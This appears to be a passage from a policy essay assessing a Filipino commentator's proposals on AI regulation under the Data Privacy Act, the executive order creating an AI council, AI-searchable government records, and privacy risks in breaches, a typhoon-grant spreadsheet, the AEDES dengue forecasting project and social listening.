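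Discrimination is the clearest gap. Ligot mentions biased algorithms in hiring and firing, but proposes nothing similar for loans or public services. His column doesn't propose a ban on discriminatory automated decisions, but his approach suggests he could add one to the Data Privacy Act, which already applies across government and business. Such a ban would answer much of the case for a bill of rights, at least where personal data is involved.

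### Enforcement and the European model

Either an amended Data Privacy Act or a new AI law could create rights that nobody enforces. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*, support the rights in House Bill 2827 and the similar House Bill 3195, but call AI bills "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms". They place the proposals in a long Philippine tradition of well-written laws that go unenforced. Their criticism also applies to Ligot's column, which proposes no extra penalties and no extra staff or money for the NPC, although the NPC would have to handle complaints from borrowers and rejected job applicants.

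Ligot says he prefers "empowering existing agencies instead of creating new bureaucracies". He could argue that the NPC already takes complaints and awards compensation, while a new AI board would first have to recruit staff and write its procedures. That argument is sensible, but an existing agency given new duties can also be short of staff, and he would need to say how Congress should pay for the work.

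Ferrer and Tupaz also argue in the Inquirer that Congress is "copying the wrong homework". They say most House AI bills follow the European Union's AI Act, with risk classes and duties for companies that develop AI. Some bills include rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The Philippines mostly uses systems built by others and has little power over developers abroad. Ferrer drafts bills for a House member, and Tupaz leads a law firm's privacy and AI practice.

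The charge does not fit House Bill 13, which has no risk classes or computing thresholds. Its five rights closely follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document that the White House published in 2022.

Ferrer and Tupaz also use the example of a refused loan, in which the model's developer is in Shanghai and the borrower has no clear way to appeal. They want a company's duties to depend on what it does. A company that refuses credit would have to explain why, and one that supplies a model to a bank would have to get it audited. Existing agencies would oversee their own sectors, with the central bank responsible for AI in lending.

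Much of this supports Ligot, who also wants to use existing agencies and worries about strict European-style rules. The Data Privacy Act puts its main duties on the organisation that controls the use of personal data, so the market vendor could complain about her local lender wherever the model came from. Ligot has not made this argument, but it is probably the best reason to start with that Act. The lender would still have a practical problem if the developer refused to disclose how the score works. An amendment could require lenders to obtain that information before they buy a model.

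In the same example, Ligot's plan is limited because his four areas of law would not give the central bank any new role. The NPC knows about personal data, but the central bank knows more about credit, so a bank examiner may be better placed than a privacy lawyer to judge whether a scoring model is sound. Ferrer and Tupaz think each sector's regulator needs clear authority and help from other agencies.

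### The bills and Executive Order No. 131

Amending the Data Privacy Act has not been quick so far. The House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 5612* (2019) would have changed the Act's definition of sensitive personal information and its rules on breach notices, among other things. *An Act Strengthening the Regulatory Framework on Data Privacy Protection* (Yap, 2022) proposed another update. Neither became law, so Ligot's claim that amendment is simpler may hold for drafting a bill but not for passing one.

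None of the separate AI bills in the previous Congress passed either, and legislators have refiled many of them, according to the Inquirer's *Shouldn’t we already have AI laws?* (2026). By June 2026, members of the present Congress had filed at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions, according to the Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*. That article, which Tupaz co-wrote, argues that a single comprehensive statute is not necessarily the only way forward and that coordination is the more pressing need.

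The House has been working on a substitute AI bill. At the second meeting of its technical working group, on 13 July 2026, the University of the Philippines centre presented the results of its forum. Of those polled, 82% wanted a law of general principles that left detailed rules to executive agencies. Only 51% favoured a new commission, and they disagreed about where in government to attach it. The forum had only 138 participants, so the figures reflect opinion among interested groups, not Filipinos generally. *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (Philippine Star, 2026) reports that the draft law has more provisions for building AI than for restricting it.

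Neither approach was near the top of the government's agenda that August. The list of priority legislation from LEDAC (2026), the council where the President and congressional leaders coordinate their plans, had 32 bills for passage and 25 others. It listed a "National AI Development Plan Bill" separately as an upcoming priority and did not include an amendment to the Data Privacy Act.

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order No. 131 on 12 November 2026. The order adopts a national AI governance framework and creates the National Artificial Intelligence Council. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) reports that the council answers directly to the president, with the Executive Secretary as chair and the economic planning secretary as vice-chair. The framework covers ethics and principles, standards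 and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and resources for carrying out the policy.

The council will coordinate and supervise the government's AI initiatives, and the presidential palace says the aim is "unified direction", according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026). A House think tank had recommended something similar in February 2025 as a stopgap until Congress legislated, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation*.

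The order partly follows Ligot's preference for working through existing agencies, although it adds a new council to coordinate them. It may also reduce the confusion over which agency leads on AI. But an executive order cannot amend the Data Privacy Act, so the vendor still lacks the statutory rights to an explanation and a human decision that Ligot proposed.

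## Using AI on public data while protecting personal data

In a post from late 2025, when legislators were debating how to restrain AI, Ligot called on government agencies to "deploy AI now to read all government PDFs and Excel sheets", make everything searchable, and then release the dataset for anyone to use. BitPinas' *AI Over Blockchain* reports the post, in which he called this "the killer use case we need now".

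The post is only a few sentences long and leaves the engineering to others, but a project like this would normally have four steps:

1. **Collection:** Software gathers files from agency websites and notes where and when it found each one.
2. **Text extraction:** This is easy with a spreadsheet. With a scanned page, the software has to guess the letters from an image and then work out which number is a price and which is a date.
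3. **Indexing:** The system records which names and figures appear in which files. A good index would also recognise two spellings of the same company.
4. **Publication:** The agency puts the dataset online for people to search or download.

A reporter could then look up every contract one company had won from 20 agencies without opening thousands of files. That would reduce what Ligot calls data poverty, because many of these records are already public but hardly anyone can use them. The government has some legal basis for the work. The E-Governance Act calls for a records and knowledge management system, according to InsiderPH's *Missed opportunities in PH data governance*, though its purpose is to help agencies share data with each other, and Ligot wants the public to have the data too.

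### The dispute over a blockchain budget

Ligot made his proposal as an alternative to putting the national budget on a blockchain, a ledger designed so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A Senate committee had held a hearing on the "Blockchain the Budget Bill" on 2 October 2025. Ligot objected that the plan tracked the budget only from the president's proposal to the version Congress enacts. "Not even disbursements," he wrote. A taxpayer could confirm that Congress had set aside 50 million pesos for a flood wall, but could not find out who received the money or how much of the work was done.

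Florin Hilbay, a former solicitor general, called the plan a "centralized database masked in jargon" and proposed a public budget website with open data for journalists and researchers. James Florentino, who works on blockchain ventures, doubted that most citizens would bother to check whether project data was on a blockchain.

Ligot's objection is good against the bill as he describes it but weaker against blockchain in general. BitPinas reports that the public works department has adopted a blockchain system for budgets and project milestones, starting with foreign-assisted projects. Milestones are the sort of information he said was missing. A blockchain can also show that an official later altered a record, which a search engine can't do by itself. Under his plan, people could partly make up for this by comparing old downloads of an open dataset with the current version.

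AI and blockchain don't help much when the original entry is false. Several people who replied to Ligot's post agreed with him about searchable records but warned that the effect on corruption would depend on the integrity of whoever manages the data. If an engineer certifies a flood wall that nobody built, AI will make the false certificate easier to find, and a blockchain will preserve it. Software might flag ten contracts with the same odd price, but someone still has to visit the sites, and someone with authority has to act.

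A Daily Tribune article (2025) proposes an anti-corruption AI commission, independent of Congress and the executive, that could open investigations when software raises an alert. Ligot's post doesn't propose a comparable body. His dataset would probably be most useful to auditors and journalists who are already looking for wrongdoing.

### What he has written about data breaches

Software that reads every government file it can reach will also read files that nobody meant to publish. Manila Bulletin's *#InformationSharing secures massive data breach* (2019) reports that the Land Transportation Office had left vehicle owners' names, plate numbers and some addresses open to the public. Passport numbers held by the Department of Foreign Affairs were also publicly visible.

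Ligot wrote about government data security in October 2023, after the hacking group Medusa stole members' records from PhilHealth, the state health insurer. Other hackers had broken into systems at the statistics authority, the science department and the police.

HackerNoon's *Understanding the Recent Data Breach in the Philippines* is very probably Ligot's work, because its subjects match the tags on his HackerNoon profile. The article warns that downloading leaked data, even out of curiosity, could violate the Data Privacy Act and the Cybercrime Prevention Act. The National Privacy Commission gave a similar warning about the PhilHealth files. This creates a problem for his later proposal, because a program that collects files automatically can't determine whether an agency meant to publish them. The operator would need a list of approved sources and a way to delete files collected by mistake.

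Ligot blames both government agencies and hackers for data leaks. In his GMA News opinion article *Gov't cyberattacks expose critical security gaps, citizen concerns*, he criticises weak investment in technology and expertise, and a tendency to play down the value of stolen data. In the South China Morning Post's *Philippines’ cybersecurity failures exposed as hackers leak state secrets, people’s data*, he points out that PhilHealth had not approved a request to renew its antivirus subscription. He also rejects the argument that hackers do a public service by exposing weak systems, because the people whose identity cards and phone numbers they release bear the risk.

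Ligot is less convincing on how far the public should trust official statements. The HackerNoon article advises readers who lack concrete evidence not to doubt the statistics authority's assurance that its national ID and civil registry systems were unaffected. PhilSTAR L!fe's *What to do to keep your data safe* (2023) quotes a LinkedIn post in which he warns against a "blanket assessment" of government systems. One agency's failure doesn't prove that another's system is weak, but outsiders can rarely get concrete evidence about a system they have no right to inspect. PhilHealth also offered reassurances before its data privacy officer estimated that 13 million to 20 million members were affected.

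The law puts a heavier duty on agencies than Ligot's advice to the public might suggest. Even the victim of a hack can be liable if negligence let the intruder reach personal data, according to Manila Bulletin's *Did Senator Gordon violate the data privacy law?* (2021). The National Privacy Commission investigated both PhilHealth and its officials, according to its *NPC Takes Firm Stand*. A commission official mentioned possible fines of up to 5 million pesos in ABS-CBN News' *Hackers may have gained access to PhilHealth records, members' data*.

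### Testing the proposal on one spreadsheet

Suppose a city has a spreadsheet of cash grants it paid families to repair their houses after a typhoon. A journalist would have good reason to want it, since corrupt officials could invent recipients or favour their relatives. But the file also contains the names and addresses of people who had just lost their roofs.

| Information in the file | Can the city publish it? | Reason |
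|---|---|---|
| Name and post of the official who approved the grant | Yes | Section 4 of the Data Privacy Act excludes facts about an official's functions |
| Company that supplied materials, and its price | Yes | A company is not a data subject |
| Total paid in each barangay | Usually | A large total identifies nobody, but a total for two families might |
| Recipient's name and amount | Arguable | Section 4 excludes discretionary financial benefits, but a grant owed to every qualifying family may not be discretionary |
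| Home address | Remove | The barangay is enough to check how the city distributed the money |
| Age, disability and social security number | Remove | These are sensitive, and the city would need a ground under Section 13 |

The implementing rules apply the Section 4 exclusions only as far as the purpose requires. Even if the city can publish a recipient's name, it can't treat the rest of the row as public.

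Deleting the obvious columns may not remove all the personal data. A clerk may have typed "widow, on dialysis" in a remarks column, and an Excel file can have hidden columns that software can still read. AI could help find such details, but it would miss some, so a person would have to check the files that describe private individuals.

Agencies have exposed personal data in much simpler files. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine government agencies leak personal information of users* (2021) reports that several agencies posted registries of freedom-of-information requests with the requesters' personal data still in them. Kris Ablan, who headed the government's freedom-of-information office, said the office required the registries but didn't ask for that data.

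Making such data searchable increases the risk. In 2020 the website Lisensya.info let users look up vehicle registrations and see owners' names, according to the National Privacy Commission's *Privacy Commission summons operators of website that exposed car owners' personal data*. The commission acted against the site over unauthorised processing and access in its *Cease and Desist Order* (2020). A government dataset with a proper legal basis would differ legally, but a stalker could use either to get from a number plate to a name. Ligot described a similar danger to PhilSTAR L!fe, saying that SIM card registration had pushed people to centralise their identities around one number and email, which was "actually riskier".

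The software might also make extraction errors, such as reading a grant of 10,000 pesos as 100,000 or shifting a column so that the money appears beside a neighbour's name. As the controller, the city would be responsible for the mistake, even if a contractor ran the software. The neighbour could demand a correction and might claim damages.

It would be harder to decide who is responsible for errors if a national department combined files from hundreds of agencies. The department would probably be responsible for errors its software introduced, and the city for errors already in the original file. Ligot doesn't say who would run the system. Corrections also wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded. An official whom the software linked to the wrong contract might find it especially hard to get the error corrected, because Section 4 could put that information outside the Act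 and its right to correction.

Ligot's post, as BitPinas reports it, includes no privacy safeguards. He has proposed safeguards elsewhere, such as human oversight of AI and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but for other purposes. He told PhilSTAR L!fe that agencies should hire security experts, invest in anti-malware and threat monitoring, and report breaches early. These measures would all help protect a searchable archive, but they don't cover which personal data to remove from it.

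The more specific safeguards are inferences from the law. The rules on proportionality and sensitive information imply that agencies should remove unnecessary personal details before release. The duty to keep data accurate implies that they should check extracted figures against the originals, link each entry to its source page and give people a simple way to report mistakes.

The E-Governance Act also requires that privacy be built into government systems from the start, according to the lawyer Gregorio Austral. The DICT must assess the privacy impact of any proposed system in the government's digital master plan that processes personal data. A searchable archive would need that assessment if it became part of the plan.

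### AEDES and aggregate data

CirroLytix's dengue project, AEDES, avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need anyone's name. The team began it at a NASA hackathon in 2019, when the Philippines reported about 420,000 dengue cases and more than 1,500 deaths. Health workers compiled reports by hand, so officials often received the figures late. *Life-Saving Data for Public Health*, an article on Data.org, explains that the team had read about researchers using Google searches to detect flu outbreaks. People look up their symptoms, and the team found that searches rose with dengue cases too.

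CirroLytix says the system uses five kinds of data: satellite images, weather records, search trends, maps of buildings and water bodies, and figures on population density and relative wealth. One model predicts cases from climate data and search trends. Another searches satellite images for stagnant water, where mosquitoes breed. A third estimates how badly an outbreak would affect an area, based on the hazard, the population's vulnerability and the local capacity to cope.

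In Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Project AEDES*, an assessment form for open technology projects, CirroLytix states that it takes case and death counts from public health department reports and does not collect, store or transfer personal information. It also uses the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet for spotting ethical problems in data projects, and recommends that people inspect predicted hotspots on site. These are the company's own statements, but the design makes them plausible. People who searched for "dengue" did not agree to help forecast an outbreak, but a trend line for a whole region doesn't identify them.

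That protection depends on the data not being too detailed. The UNICEF Venture Fund page reports that AEDES moved from monthly regional figures to weekly provincial ones, which are more useful and still cover large populations. A weekly count for a single barangay could reveal a patient's identity, because neighbours might know which child was ill. Medical students and doctors who tested the system asked for demographic analysis, disease tracking and a way to create community databases. If CirroLytix added a patient database, it could no longer argue that AEDES has no personal data.

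AEDES is a good example of protecting privacy by using less intrusive data, but whether it helps prevent dengue is less certain. CirroLytix says that changes to the forecasting method improved accuracy, but it gave no figures in its 2024 account. A study of whether AEDES forecasts helped a community dengue programme in Zamboanga City was still under way in June that year.

### Social listening and consent

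Ligot lists social listening, the analysis of people's online posts, among his methods in HackerNoon's *Meet the Writer*. The AEDES form also mentions social listening, but the project's current data list includes search trends and no social media posts, so the term there may refer to searches. The difference matters for privacy because a post can include a person's name, face and location.

In his 2025 interview, Ligot traces his interest in public-interest data to a typhoon season when his team was tracking reports on social media. He recalls thinking, "This is a cry for help." A person who posts from a flooded roof presumably wants rescuers to read it, and the Data Privacy Act allows processing to protect someone's vital interests. But that person has not clearly agreed to let a company keep the post for years or use it to train a commercial product, and the company would need a lawful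 ground to do either, even though the post is public.

For disaster response, an analyst can remove much of the risk by counting calls for help in each area and deleting the names once rescuers no longer need them. These steps work less well for disinformation, which Ligot says his team has also studied by building systems that map the networks behind it. Such a map has to distinguish one account from another and may reveal the owners' political affiliations, which the Act treats as sensitive. A company therefore couldn't rely on legitimate interest, and few people spreading false stories would consent to the analysis. The research exclusion might cover an academic study, but it would be a weaker defence for a firm that monitored named critics for a client.

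Mistakes can also do more damage here than in a dengue forecast. The map could show people who shared a false story because they believed it alongside people paid to spread it. Ligot says in the interview that the effect of such tools depends on "who's holding the reins". He doesn't explain there how his team gets consent for social listening, or what it does when it can't get consent.
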